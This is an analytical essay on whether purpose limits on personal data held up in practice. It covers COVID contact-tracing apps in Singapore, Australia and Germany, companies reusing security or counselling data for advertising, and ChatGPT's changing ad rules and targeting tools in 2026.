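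The public learned of all this through an audit. The state's Auditor General, who reviews a selection of government software each year, asked the health department about access to SafeWA data in March 2021, and the department disclosed the police orders. The government knew by April but told the public only in mid-June, according to The Conversation. Ministers first spoke of two serious crimes, but the audit found three disclosures, according to ZDNet's *Auditor finds WA Police accessed SafeWA data 3 times*. The auditor also found that the department did not monitor its access logs for unauthorised use, so the count of three formal disclosures to the police does not rule out improper access by people who already had a login.

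McGowan asked the police to stop using check-in data, and they refused. On 15 June 2021 the government introduced a bill to bar the use of the data for general criminal investigations, and Parliament passed it two days later. The act covered everything collected since check-in became compulsory and overrode conflicting laws. Breaking it was punishable by up to three years in prison. Morris and Bunn argue that an act so short and so quickly passed could easily have been in place from the start.

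This repair restored the original promise for the future, but it could not take back the data the police already had. There is little evidence of how well it lasted. The Western Australian Auditor General's *COVID-19 Contact Tracing System* (2022) reviewed who, including outside vendors, could access the health department's wider contact-tracing database, but this does not show whether the police obtained any more SafeWA data. It is also unclear whether the data was worth the damage, because the killer pleaded guilty and no trial showed what the check-ins had contributed.

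### Germany: a written ban and two readings of it

Germany already had the kind of law that Western Australia lacked. From November 2020, the federal Infection Protection Act allowed contact data collected under it to be used only for tracing infections. Lawmakers had reason to be explicit because police in Bavaria and elsewhere had used restaurants' paper contact lists in unrelated investigations that summer, according to an expert quoted in the Science Media Center's *Luca-App*.

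As an added technical safeguard, Luca kept its data encrypted until both the venue and the local health office agreed to unlock it, according to DW's *German police under fire for misuse of COVID app* (2022). The company behind the app said that police often asked it for data and that it routinely refused.

In November 2021 a man fell as he left a restaurant in Mainz and died of his injuries. Investigators looking for witnesses went to the health office, which obtained the details of 21 guests through the contact-tracing app Luca and passed them on. *Germany’s Covid tracing app data used illegally by police* (Murphy, 2022) relays reports that the health office had simulated an infection at the restaurant at the police's request. The encryption worked as its designers intended, but they had relied on the health office to unlock data only when somebody was infected.

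The authorities involved soon conceded that they had acted unlawfully, according to a statement by Rhineland-Palatinate's data protection commissioner, *Nach Erhebung und Nutzung von Kontaktdaten aus der LUCA-App durch die Staatsanwaltschaft* (LfDI Rheinland-Pfalz, 2022). The commissioner investigated, found an unlawful change of purpose, and lodged a formal objection with the justice ministry (LfDI Rheinland-Pfalz, *Tätigkeitsbericht zum Datenschutz 2022*, 2023).

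The chief prosecutor's office in Koblenz, which supervises the Mainz prosecutors, concluded instead that the access had been lawful. *Nutzung von Corona-Kontaktdaten* (Ministerium der Justiz Rheinland-Pfalz, 2022) reports this view, but the ministry offered the reasons only in a confidential session. The office's public reasoning on other cases suggests how it read the ban. Prosecutors had also used paper contact lists to investigate two attempted killings and a series of thefts by a gang. The Koblenz office approved all three uses because the crimes were serious and the interest in solving them outweighed the guests' privacy. It rejected only the use of a contact slip to identify a customer who had sexually insulted a waitress.

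The text of the act has no exception for serious crimes. Prosecutors nevertheless weighed the ban against the gravity of each offence, which gave them something like Singapore's list of exceptions without a vote in parliament. The commissioner's reading fits the text better, and it means the limit was broken. Even if the Koblenz office was right, guests who relied on the ban's plain wording had less protection than they thought.

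The state stopped requiring venues to record their guests and cancelled its contract with Luca, but nobody repaired the limit itself. The commissioner and the justice minister both gave these changes as a reason not to expect further cases. The commissioner received a few tips that businesses had used their guests' contact details for advertising, and told those responsible that this was unlawful and they had to delete the data.

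### COVIDSafe: a statute with inspectors

COVIDSafe was the Australian federal government's app, separate from SafeWA. It used Bluetooth to record which users had been close to one another but did not record where. Users who tested positive could agree to upload their record of contacts to a national database.

The government launched the app in late April 2020 under an emergency order that confined the data to contact tracing, and a statute replaced the order on 16 May. The statute overrode conflicting laws, and misuse of the data carried up to five years in prison. The statute also gave the national privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), new inspection powers and a duty to report every six months. The Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security (IGIS) checked the six intelligence agencies it oversees and reported to the OAIC five times between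 November 2020 and November 2022, according to IGIS's *Cross-agency Matters*.

IGIS found that one or more intelligence agencies had picked up COVIDSafe data while collecting other data, for instance under a warrant, according to iTnews' *COVIDSafe data 'incidentally' collected by intelligence agencies in first six months*. It would not name the agencies. The statute permitted such incidental collection if the agency did not open the data and deleted it as soon as practicable. OAIC's *COVIDSafe Report November 2021–May 2022* noted that it happened again later, but IGIS found no evidence that any agency had deliberately targeted, decrypted, accessed or used the data.

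The OAIC identified 20 medium and 23 low privacy risks in how state and territory health authorities handled the data, including copies that three of them had made in paper or electronic records. *COVIDSafe Assessment 4* found a high risk because the body running the database had no measures to stop the use of registration data awaiting deletion. The OAIC's willingness to report such faults makes it more believable when it finds no serious misuse.

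The health minister decided in August 2022 that the app was no longer needed. In the final report, *COVIDSafe Report May–November 2022*, Commissioner Falk (2022) confirmed that the health department had deleted all the data from the national database. The regulator had received no complaints or data breach notices, and Falk concluded that the protections had worked effectively (OAIC, 2022).

COVIDSafe comfortably passes two parts of the test, but there is little evidence that anyone wanted the data. Sadler's *Govt fails to deliver COVIDSafe report* notes that by mid-2021 the app had found only 17 close contacts, all in New South Wales. A detective looking for witnesses to a shooting would much rather have a list of named people who were at the venue. The incidental collection gave some agencies an opportunity to misuse the data, but that is weaker evidence than an attempt would be.

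The statute required the health minister to report every six months on how well the app worked. Sadler's article also notes that the minister had delivered no reports fourteen months after the launch, while the OAIC had already tabled two.

### Exposure notification: no list to hand over

In 2020, Apple and Google added exposure notification to iPhones and Android phones, as software that health authorities could build apps on. Each phone broadcasts random codes that change every few minutes and stores the codes it hears from other phones. If a user tests positive and agrees, the app uploads the keys that generated that user's codes. Other phones download the keys and check for a match themselves, so the server never receives a list of who met whom.

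Storing the log on the phone would not have been enough. According to Smart Nation, TraceTogether also did that, deleted entries after 25 days and uploaded them only when the user chose to. Exposure notification has no register linking users' random IDs to their phone numbers and identity details, but Singapore's government kept one for TraceTogether. Authorised officers could decrypt an uploaded log and use the register to turn it into a list of names.

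The Mainz method would not have worked against this design, as 9to5Mac observed at the time. A faked infection would have sent warnings to nearby phones but no names to the health office. The same protection also kept the names from honest contact tracers.

Some gaps remain. Police can still seize and examine an individual phone, and Apple and Google control future versions of the software. Some countries also added a check-in feature that worked outside the system and kept its own records. Still, according to a summary reproduced by Omnilex, Switzerland's data protection commissioner counted the country's Covid app, which used exposure notification, as a success for its decentralised design, which used little data.

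There is no sign that any police force tried to get contact lists from this system, so by the strict test the limit is untested. That matters less for a limit built into the design than for a promise, because engineers can study the design before anyone makes a demand and work out what data a court order could obtain from the server.

### The five systems compared

| System | Commitment | Pressure | Outcome | How we know |
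| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TraceTogether (Singapore) | Public promise, then a statute with seven categories of exception | One police request; members of Parliament wanted more exceptions | Promise broken, then narrowed by law; no later police use reported | Ministers' own statements |
| SafeWA (Western Australia) | Premier's promise, then a statute | Seven police attempts in under six months | Promise broken by three disclosures, then repaired | State Auditor General |
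| Luca (Germany) | Federal ban, plus encryption that the venue and health office could unlock | Frequent police requests, according to the operator | Police obtained data on 21 people; the regulator found this unlawful, but senior prosecutors disagreed | Press reports and the state data protection commissioner |
| COVIDSafe (Australia) | Statute with prison terms and regular inspection | Incidental collection; little sign of demand | No evidence of forbidden use; deletion confirmed | Reports by the OAIC and IGIS |
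| Exposure notification (Apple and Google) | Technical design | No sign of demands for contact lists | No central record of contacts to hand over | The design itself |

The evidence is strongest on promises not backed by law. In both Singapore and Western Australia, police used powers they already had, which a minister's assurance could not remove. In Western Australia, this happened nine days after check-in became compulsory. The explanation is legal and easy to follow, so it does not depend on a large sample.

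Comparing the statutes is harder. Germany's ban failed at least once, by the regulator's account, while Australia's inspectors found no misuse of COVIDSafe. Regular inspection and the threat of prison may explain the difference, but so may the data each app held. Germany's Luca app held the names of people who had been at a particular restaurant, while COVIDSafe held very little that a detective could use. The countries also differ in police powers, courts and how much officials disclose, and five systems are far too few to separate these influences.

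Western Australia comes closest to a controlled comparison, because COVIDSafe and SafeWA operated there at the same time. The police made seven attempts to get SafeWA data, and there is no report that they sought any from COVIDSafe. But COVIDSafe's database was less useful as well as better protected, so its legal protection may not explain the difference. A more convincing test would put data as useful to police as SafeWA's under COVIDSafe's statute and have inspectors report on it every six months.

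## Company promises about data given for safety

Police had to request contact-tracing data from whoever held it, but a company that wants to reuse its own data already has it, and usually wrote the promise limiting its use. In the cases below, people gave a phone number, answers to a health questionnaire or an account of a crisis because an organisation had offered to protect or help them.

### Phone numbers given to secure an account

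With two-factor authentication, a user logs in by entering a password and then a code sent to their phone. Facebook and Twitter both collected phone numbers for this purpose and let advertisers use them.

To use the advertising tools, an advertiser uploads a list of phone numbers or email addresses, and the platform shows the advertiser's ads to the accounts that have those details. *Facebook Can Target Your Phone Number for Ads* (Fleishman 2018) explains that advertisers collect such lists from their own customers or get them from data brokers. A clothing shop, for instance, can reach its past customers. Gizmodo's *Facebook Is Giving Advertisers Access to Your Shadow Contact Information* gives the example of a casino reaching people it suspects of a gambling addiction.

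Outside researchers discovered Facebook's practice by testing for it. In *Investigating sources of PII used in Facebook's targeted advertising* (2019), Venkatadri, Lucherini and colleagues gave contact details to Facebook through test accounts. They then posed as advertisers, uploaded the same details and watched the audience sizes Facebook reported. Phone numbers given for two-factor authentication became available for ad targeting within a couple of weeks, even with every relevant privacy control at its strictest setting.

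Facebook did not dispute the findings. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that the company used people's information "to offer a more personalized experience" and that users could set up two-factor authentication without a phone number, which had been possible for four months. A year earlier, Facebook had denied to the same reporter that it used contact details from other people's address books for advertising, but the researchers found that it did.

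In July 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, announced that Facebook would pay $5 billion to settle a privacy case in which the phone numbers were a small part. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiff's Consent Motion for Entry of Stipulated Order* (2019), the FTC based the penalty on about 900 million views of pages with allegedly deceptive privacy statements, counting each view as a violation of an order that Facebook had accepted in 2012. The charge over the phone numbers was separate and did not rest on that order, so one can infer almost nothing from the $5 billion about what misusing them cost Facebook. Facebook neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The settlement also imposed a new 20-year order and banned Facebook from using phone numbers for advertising if it had obtained them for a security feature (FTC,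 2019).

Twitter asked for phone numbers and email addresses with phrases such as "Safeguard your account". According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, and Other Equitable Relief* (2022), about 2 million people gave a number for two-factor authentication, 37 million gave a number or address in case they needed to recover a lost account, and 104 million responded when Twitter asked them to re-authenticate, for instance after it had detected suspicious activity. Most of the people affected were therefore trying to get back into their accounts, not signing up for extra protection.

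Advertisers could match their lists against these email addresses starting in January 2014 and against the phone numbers starting in September 2014. Twitter disclosed this in October 2019, less than three months after the Facebook settlement. It said the data "may have inadvertently been used" for advertising, as quoted in DW's *Twitter security phone numbers used for targeted ads* (2019). The government alleged that Twitter knew or should have known that it was violating a 2011 order against misrepresenting how it protected users' contact details. The use could have been inadvertent if Twitter stored the security numbers with all its other phone numbers, but that would mean nobody at the company had checked for more than five years while the order was in force.

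Twitter agreed in 2022 to pay $150 million. It also had to tell users what it had done, offer two-factor authentication that needs no phone number, and submit to regular independent assessments. The new order bars it from using the illegally collected details for advertising. This ban is narrower than Facebook's, which covers any number obtained for security. Twitter's order seems to let it collect new numbers and use them for advertising if it discloses that use.

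The FTC concluded from the Twitter case that a disclaimer elsewhere on a website is unlikely to cure a misleading statement made when a company asks for data. Users of Western Australia's SafeWA app had no such protection when the premier promised more than the app's privacy policy did.

### BetterHelp's questionnaire

BetterHelp, an online counselling service, asked new customers about their mental health and told them their answers would stay private. In 2020, journalists at Jezebel reported that BetterHelp was sharing data with Facebook. In 2023, the FTC alleged that the company had passed email addresses, IP addresses and some questionnaire information to Facebook, Snapchat, Pinterest and the advertising company Criteo.

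BetterHelp paid $7.8 million to fund customer refunds, and the FTC banned it from sharing health data for advertising. The company admitted no wrongdoing, called the practice standard in the industry and said it had never given advertisers customers' names or clinical data from therapy sessions. That defence does not address much of the problem, because an email address on a list of BetterHelp's customers already shows that its owner has sought counselling.

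### Crisis Text Line and Loris

Crisis Text Line is an American charity whose volunteers answer text messages from people in distress. According to Vice's *Crisis Text Line and the Silicon Valleyfication of Everything* (2022), the charity's website promised in 2016 that it "will NEVER share data", and the charity deleted that wording the following year. It later shared conversations, with identifying details removed, with Loris, a for-profit company started by the charity's founder, Nancy Lublin. By August 2021 Loris was offering software that helps customer-service staff read a customer's mood. The BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship* quotes Loris as saying that the software drew on an analysis of nearly 200 million messages.

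The technology researcher danah boyd (2022), who had sat on the charity's board from the start, describes in *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* how it came to share data with Loris. The charity had to store conversations so that one volunteer could take over from another. It then used them to train volunteers, and later to decide whom to answer first when too many people wrote at once. Next it gave outside researchers controlled access. Finally, it signed a similar agreement with Loris, which could use the data only to build training models that would improve mental health more broadly.

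Each step had a reason and resembled the one before. boyd still thinks it would have been unethical not to use past conversations to train volunteers, and it is hard to disagree. Even the agreement with Loris had a purpose limit, but making software for handling customer complaints is very different from improving mental health. This is close to function creep as Koops defines it, although the board voted on whether to create Loris.

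Crisis Text Line's defence was stronger than much of the coverage suggested. It said it had removed all personally identifiable information, its relationship with Loris was public, and first-time texters received the terms in an automatic reply. boyd adds that the charity needed money. Large technology companies were sending it people in crisis and paying little or nothing towards the cost. The charity's stake in Loris could have funded the crisis service through dividends or a sale. The board turned down insurers and others who wanted to buy the data outright.

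Removing names protects people, and none of the reports by the BBC, Vice or Popular Science describes anyone identifying a texter. But it does not address the objection to the purpose, because a person can reasonably mind that a company used their messages from a crisis to improve customer service, even if nobody knows who sent them. The disclosure is a weaker defence. boyd, who voted for the arrangement, writes that terms of service are not consent and that nobody in crisis reads them. boyd presents the revenue as a possibility and gives no figure for what the stake earned.

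Politico published its investigation on 28 January 2022. Three days later Brendan Carr, a member of the Federal Communications Commission, wrote to ask the charity to end the arrangement, and it did so that evening, according to Popular Science's *One of the biggest suicide prevention hotlines amends its data-sharing practices*. The charity rewrote its terms and asked Loris to delete the data, but this left open what would happen to software already built with it. These reports mention no fine. The charity told the BBC that Loris had not accessed any data since the beginning of 2020, so the announcement ended a permission Loris was no longer using.

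### Overseers inside the organisation

Crisis Text Line's board could have stopped the sharing, and one of its members, danah boyd, had spent a career on the ethics of technology. The board rejected plans to give Loris full access to the charity's systems but approved the company. Some directors saw Loris as a way to reduce financial risk. boyd hoped that training more people to handle crises would leave fewer people needing the line.

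In June 2020 employees brought the board serious concerns about the organisation, including some about data. The board ordered three audits and froze the agreement with Loris, but put off deciding whether to end it until 2022. As chair, boyd deliberately gave priority to the staff's other concerns. A volunteer, Tim Reierson, also objected internally, and the charity dismissed him in August 2021, Vice reported. Public criticism then led to the end of the agreement within three days, after the board had postponed the decision for about 18 months. boyd now says that the board was wrong and that, in hindsight, a vote for Loris would have been a mistake.

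Lack of expertise doesn't explain this. The directors had to keep the charity solvent and protect the people who texted it, and they weighed those duties against each other in private.

DeepMind, a British AI company that Google bought in 2014, set up DeepMind Health in 2016. The unit's main product, Streams, was an app that alerted hospital staff to patients with signs of acute kidney injury. The unit promised on its website that patient data would "never be connected to Google accounts or services".

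The company appointed nine unpaid outsiders to scrutinise this work. They signed no non-disclosure agreements and had to publish a report every year. They could commission their own experts at DeepMind's expense, and they commissioned a legal opinion and a security review. But DeepMind's head of applied AI had the final say on new appointments. Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI* also relays a report that members had questioned their access to information and the weight of their recommendations.

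In June 2018 the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) identified almost exactly what would go wrong. It asked whether Alphabet, which owned both Google and DeepMind, could order the unit to break a promise, and how much a new chief executive could change. It questioned whether anyone could rely on the promise about Google accounts and services, since one research project already planned to use Google's cloud. It recommended finding ways to make public commitments survive a change of leadership or a decision by the owner. King (2018), in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, praised the reviewers for challenges that "make us better".

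Five months later, Hassabis, Suleyman and King (2018) announced in *Scaling Streams with Google* that the Streams team would join Google. The company planned to wind up the panel. A spokesperson said it had been designed for a British entity and was unlikely to suit a global effort, according to a Financial Times article that BIIA reproduced as *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data*. The legal scholar Julia Powles said the move proved that the promise had been meaningless without a contract behind it. Julian Huppert, who had chaired the panel, was confident that Google would handle the data properly because the hospitals still controlled it.

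Whether this broke the promise depends on how the promise is read. None of these sources shows that patient data reached a Google account or an advertising system. But many people had understood the promise to mean that Google would not handle the records, and the team that handled them would now work for Google.

The panel could publish its views but could not block the transfer, while the charity's board could have ended the sharing but did not disclose its doubts. A drafter who wants an internal body to protect a limit should give it the power both to publish its views and to block data sharing. The organisation should also be unable to dissolve the body or choose its members alone, since it could then remove the protection at its next reorganisation.

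### The limits that survived

The hospitals' contracts gave them firmer protection than DeepMind's public promise, because they allowed the company to use patient data only on the hospitals' instructions. The Royal Free, the London hospital trust that first used DeepMind's Streams app, had to commission an audit after the UK's data protection regulator found that the trust had broken the law by supplying patient records to test the app. The auditor, the law firm Linklaters, concluded that DeepMind used patient information only to provide Streams.

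The contracts also gave the hospitals a say in the move to Google. Of the six hospital trusts involved, only Yeovil declined to transfer, according to IT Pro's *Google swallows DeepMind's health division* (2018). This shows that a hospital could refuse, though it was not a privacy protest, since Yeovil said it did not need Streams at the time.

This limit comes fairly close to having held. An outside audit found no forbidden use, though the hospital had hired the auditor. However, the audit came before the move to Google, and there is little sign that anyone at DeepMind wanted to use the data for anything else. The review panel had found no plan to sell the data or use it for advertising.

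The British charity Shout is a better comparison because somebody clearly wanted to use its data in the way that was forbidden. Shout ran its text service on Crisis Text Line's software and shared anonymised data with the American charity. Shout's contract allowed Crisis Text Line to use this data only to provide and improve the platform for Shout. Both charities told the BBC that none of it went to Loris, which was receiving the same sort of conversations from American texters. No independent party seems to have checked this, so under the strict test the limit counts as untested. Still, Crisis Text Line treated two similar sets of data differently, and the obvious difference is that Shout had a contract to enforce.

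In both cases, an organisation could help enforce the limit by withdrawing its data or suing. A patient or texter alone could do very little. Crisis Text Line's refusal to sell data outright is an exception. Its board turned down offers from several groups without an outside partner holding it to the limit, though boyd's account is the only source for this.

### Who notices, and what it costs

| Case | Who could change the promise | Who brought the new use to light | Penalty |
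| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook | The company | Academic researchers | Part of a $5 billion settlement |
| Twitter | The company | Twitter itself | $150 million |
| BetterHelp | The company | Journalists, then the FTC | $7.8 million |
| Crisis Text Line | Its board | Politico | None reported |
| DeepMind Health | DeepMind and its parent company | DeepMind's own announcement | None reported |

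None of the people who had given the data appear in the third column. A Facebook user could see which advertisers had them on a list, but not which phone number or email address had produced the match. Mislove, one of the researchers, suggested that Facebook should show this. That would give users an easy way to check a promise themselves.

Twitter's $150 million penalty equaled about 18 days of its 2019 advertising revenue of $2.99 billion, or roughly $1 for each person affected. How much the security data added to that revenue is unknown. If revenue had stayed at its 2019 level, a 1% increase from the data would have covered the penalty in about five years, which is about as long as advertisers could match the phone numbers. If a company expects regulators to discover only half of such practices, a gain half that size is enough to make the risk worthwhile.

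This calculation leaves out bad publicity and years of compulsory assessments, which may worry executives more than the fine. It also assumes that someone at the company made it, and Twitter's account suggests that nobody did. A larger fine does little to prevent misuse that the company hasn't noticed. Storing phone numbers given for security where the advertising system cannot read them would help more. It would also guard against deliberate misuse, at least until someone openly decided to connect the two systems.

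The FTC's cases also have limited reach, because they punish deception. The FTC accused Facebook and Twitter of failing to disclose that they used the phone numbers for advertising, and a company that clearly discloses such a use when it asks for the data is much harder to accuse. This rewards companies for promising less. For example, OpenAI's statement that teenagers are "not currently" shown advertisements would be difficult to break, because it describes only the present.

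Inferences will be harder to check than phone numbers. Venkatadri and colleagues could give Facebook a number they controlled and then look for that exact number from the advertiser's side. A researcher can't plant an estimate of distress in the same way, so they would have to compare matched users, as with the model that Williams and colleagues trained, and rule out the ordinary content of the conversations as the cause of any difference.

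## Advertising in chatbots

Facebook and Twitter let advertisers use phone numbers that people had supplied for security, without clearly telling those people. OpenAI has mostly changed its advertising rules in public and keeps a dated changelog, so anyone can follow how its limits changed during their first year.

### OpenAI's rules, month by month

OpenAI published its advertising principles on 16 January 2026 in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*. It promised never to sell users' data to advertisers, to keep conversations private from them, and not to let advertising influence ChatGPT's answers. During its test of ads, it would not show them to users who said they were under 18 or whom it predicted to be under 18, or near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". It planned to start by matching ads to the current conversation.

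When the test began on 9 February, OpenAI was also using past chats and the user's reactions to earlier ads, as it explained in *Testing ads in ChatGPT*. It had signalled this expansion in its January principles, which mentioned that users could turn personalisation off. The table combines the changelog in OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) with a timeline from PPC Land's *OpenAI drops 25,000 user floor for ChatGPT ad exclusion audiences* (2026).

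| 2026 | Change | What it affects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February | Past chats and reactions to ads help to choose the next ad | Data used |
| April | OpenAI stops blocking ads by default where users seek medical, legal or financial advice | Where ads appear |
| May | OpenAI explains how it reviews ads | Explanation only |
| May | Some advertisers can upload lists of contact details | Data used |
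| July | OpenAI spells out which health and finance products advertisers may promote, and in which countries | Who may advertise |
| August | OpenAI clarifies its rules on job and housing ads, then admits legal services in the United States | Who may advertise |
| August | Advertisers' websites send OpenAI scrambled customer details from web forms by default | Data used |
| About 31 August | Advertisers can use short contact lists to exclude people | Data used |
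| November | OpenAI describes in more detail the situations in which it shows no ads | Where ads appear |

Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* counted four rule changes between March and 10 August. Only the April change clearly loosened a limit on where ads could appear, so the count makes the rules sound less stable than they were. Still, the rules were changing quickly. The article said ads for legal services were prohibited, but OpenAI allowed them before the end of August.

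OpenAI now approves some American health and finance advertisers case by case. They can promote health insurance, dental care, medical tests, credit cards and personal loans, among other things, but not debt settlement or credit repair. OpenAI still refuses political, gambling and alcohol advertising.

The April change made two of OpenAI's public statements inconsistent. Its February announcement still rules out ads near "health", while its current help page refers to "personal health". Someone who had read only the announcement would not expect an ad beside a question about migraine tablets, but the newer rule allows one.

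SE Ranking, a company that sells ad tracking, ran 50,006 commercial prompts in the United States on 23 July and got ads on 26% of them, and on 29% of those in its healthcare category. Search Engine Journal points out that this doesn't show OpenAI broke its rules, because the prompts were commercial queries, not accounts of someone's illness. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026), published by the Brookings Institution, is a large-scale analysis of who sees ads on the free and low-cost plans. Research on ad delivery can find differences between groups of users, but establishing which inference caused them requires further evidence.

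### Looser rules on ads, closer inferences about people

A system can keep ads out of conversations about health just by recognising the topic, but OpenAI's current rule requires a judgement about the person. It bars ads where someone discloses grief, loneliness, coercion, unstable housing, a serious illness or serious financial hardship, and where a user has become unhealthily dependent on ChatGPT. A passing reference does not necessarily block an ad.

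A user who asks how personal loans work may see an ad for one, but a user who says she can't pay the rent should not. The distinction is sensible, since a blanket ban would cost OpenAI money and do little to protect the first user. But to make it, OpenAI has to estimate which users are in trouble. It may already have made such estimates for safety reasons, but its advertising business now depends on them too.

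OpenAI lists the general topics a person discusses among the signals it uses to predict age, so keeping ads from teenagers involves examining what all users talk about.

OpenAI's placement rules cover whether an ad may appear in a conversation, but not whether a conversation about a bereavement may help to choose an ad the next day. With personalisation on, OpenAI may use past chats and memory to select ads, and its published ad policies make no exception for chats that were too sensitive to carry ads themselves. It may have an internal rule against this. Drafters should still limit the use of sensitive conversations separately, because a ban on ads in those conversations does not restrict what the system learns from them.

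### Consent in Europe

The table of purposes in the 4 June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* had no entry for advertising. By 24 August, OpenAI had added entries for personalised ads, generic ads, and reports to advertisers on how their ads performed.

Using past chats to personalise ads requires the user's consent. If a user refuses, OpenAI can still show generic ads based on the current chat, location, time of day and type of device. It shows these ads on the basis of "legitimate interests", a legal ground that does not require consent.

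When ads reached 31 European countries in late August, OpenAI had not yet turned on personalisation in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. It will ask users to opt in before personalised ads begin, according to *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026).

Consent to personalised ads covers the use of past chats, but not the age estimation needed to withhold ads from teenagers. OpenAI lists age estimation under a separate purpose, alongside legal obligations and the protection of users, so it can still estimate the age of a user who refuses personalised ads. This makes sense, since a teenager could otherwise avoid the protection by clicking "no".

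### Lists of 25,000 people

Advertisers can also use conclusions they have already drawn about people. In *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign*, OpenAI explains how to upload email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising IDs and match them against ChatGPT accounts. Facebook and Twitter used the same technique to match advertisers' lists against phone numbers that users had provided for security, although nothing indicates that OpenAI matches against numbers given only for that purpose.

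An advertiser can aim ads at the people on a list, or change its bid for them, only if at least 25,000 of them match. The bid can range from a tenth of the usual maximum to ten times it. In July the same minimum applied to lists used to exclude people, but OpenAI has since dropped that requirement. PPC Land defends the difference, arguing that excluding a few customers does not focus a campaign on anybody. If an advertiser combines the two kinds of list, at least 25,000 people must remain after the exclusions.

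The 25,000-match minimum partly fulfills OpenAI's February promise of "guardrails to prevent narrow ads targeting". Cox (2026), in *ChatGPT Ads Target Your Phone Number, Email*, warned that almost anyone could place ads in a person's ChatGPT session by uploading that person's number. Cox is right that the tool is easy to use, but a stalker could not target one person alone, because the number would have to be in a list with at least 24,999 other matches.

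A list can meet a minimum size and still be harmful. A lender could upload a list of 30,000 customers who often pay late and bid more to reach them. OpenAI's *Ad Tools Terms* (2026) forbid this by banning data on financial distress, health and other sensitive matters. They also ban lists bought from data brokers and any attempt to infer sensitive information about people.

These are promises by advertisers, and OpenAI cannot easily check them because a list of email addresses does not show why the people are on it. OpenAI's *Ad Tools DPA*, its data-processing agreement with advertisers, also forbids list names that imply a sensitive category. This keeps a label such as "late payers" out of OpenAI's systems, but a dishonest lender could call the same list "autumn customers", and it would look the same to OpenAI as an honest lender's list. To find the breach, an auditor would need the lender's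 records of how it chose the people on the list.

### Meta, DeepAI and Anthropic

Meta limits the use of chats more directly than OpenAI does. In October 2025 it announced that, from 16 December, it would use people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to personalise posts and ads on its platforms. A user who talks about hiking might see ads for boots. Meta said it would not show ads based on conversations about religious or philosophical beliefs, sexual orientation, political views, health, racial or ethnic origin, or trade union membership. The change did not initially apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Elsewhere, users could adjust their ad settings but had no separate way to opt out.

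Meta's exclusion applies wherever a conversation's contents might be used, so it covers a case that OpenAI's placement rules miss, in which something a user says on Monday influences the ads they see on Tuesday. But Meta's list resembles the sensitive categories in privacy law and does not name loneliness, grief or debt. OpenAI names all three (debt as "serious financial hardship"), but only to decide where ads may appear. A stronger limit would apply Meta's rule to the situations on OpenAI's list.

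DeepAI's chatbot shows what can happen without effective limits. Between 12 and 17 March 2026, a reporter for The Capitol Forum sent it 52 prompts on subjects such as health, religion and immigration, claiming in each to be 12 years old. DeepAI displayed ads in 45 cases, according to The Capitol Forum's *Privacy Policy* (2026). When the reporter posed as a boy with depression, DeepAI showed an ad for a $39.99 meditation course that promised to help end clinical depression and listed one previous student on its page.

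DeepAI's founder, Kevin Baragona, said that the system generates ads almost instantly by combining the user's prompt with a product, and does not share the messages with the brand. Amazon said that unauthorised third parties had created the ads for Audible, its audiobook service. DeepAI's terms require under-18s to have an adult's supervision, but this does little to protect a child who has just typed in their age.

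In the test, ads appeared beside a self-described child's questions about depression and pregnancy. This does not show that DeepAI sought out children, because the reporter did not repeat the prompts with an adult's age. DeepAI's chatbot did take the age into account, and in one case warned against taking supplements "at your age" just above an ad for a course about testosterone supplements. The age given in the conversation was enough to withhold the ad, but the advertising system either did not receive it or did not use it.

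Anthropic has said that its assistant, Claude, will stay ad-free, according to *ChatGPT begins testing ads while keeping answers independent and conversations private*. The company argues that ads don't belong in conversations that involve sensitive topics or long reasoning. Users can easily check this promise because they would notice an ad, and a chatbot without ads doesn't need a signal for when to withhold them. But it is still a company promise, and the company could change its position. In 2024 OpenAI's Sam Altman called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling", according to *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, and OpenAI was selling ads two years later.

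### What critics fear, and what has come to light

OpenAI's best argument for advertising is that it funds access for people who cannot or will not pay. Users can turn off personalisation, delete their advertising data or choose a free version without ads, though that version allows fewer messages and may not include image generation. Advertisers receive total views and clicks, but not users' chats. OpenAI reported in March that ads had not affected its measures of users' trust and that few people dismissed the ads.

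Those measures are OpenAI's own, and an average could easily hide harm to a small group. If ads badly affected the 2% of users who were in crisis, the overall average would barely move.

OpenAI's promise not to give chats to advertisers matters too, but it does not stop OpenAI from drawing conclusions from those chats or receiving other data, such as advertisers' reports of what a user bought. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now tracks users for ads by default*, OpenAI has since April also shared identifiers such as email addresses with outside advertising companies to promote its own products, and the setting is on by default for free users. OpenAI says it does not share chats for this purpose.

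Critics fear that companies will use signs of distress to sell things. Clarence Okoh, a lawyer at the advocacy group TechTonic Justice, told The Capitol Forum that companies could use people's prompts to offer them "products that prey on your vulnerability". The DeepAI test partly supports this fear, since the meditation ad closely matched the supposed boy's depression. Neither that test nor SE Ranking's data shows OpenAI using distress to choose or price ads in ChatGPT. They also don't show my-lender-style misuse of contact lists, which OpenAI's tools make possible even though its terms forbid it.

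The commercial pressure is well documented, however. According to PPC Land, OpenAI reported at the end of August that its advertising revenue was running at $1 billion a year. Many businesses would like to use inferences about ChatGPT's users, which was not true of the data held by COVIDSafe, the Australian contact-tracing app.

### How to withhold an ad without exposing the user

To keep ads from minors or people in distress, an advertising system must receive some signal of their status. Anyone who can read that signal can also use it to find these people.

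In a safer design, the safety system keeps the age estimate and any judgement about distress. Before choosing an ad, the advertising system receives only a yes or no on whether it may show one. In a riskier design, the advertising system stores the age estimate or distress score itself, alongside the user's location and language.

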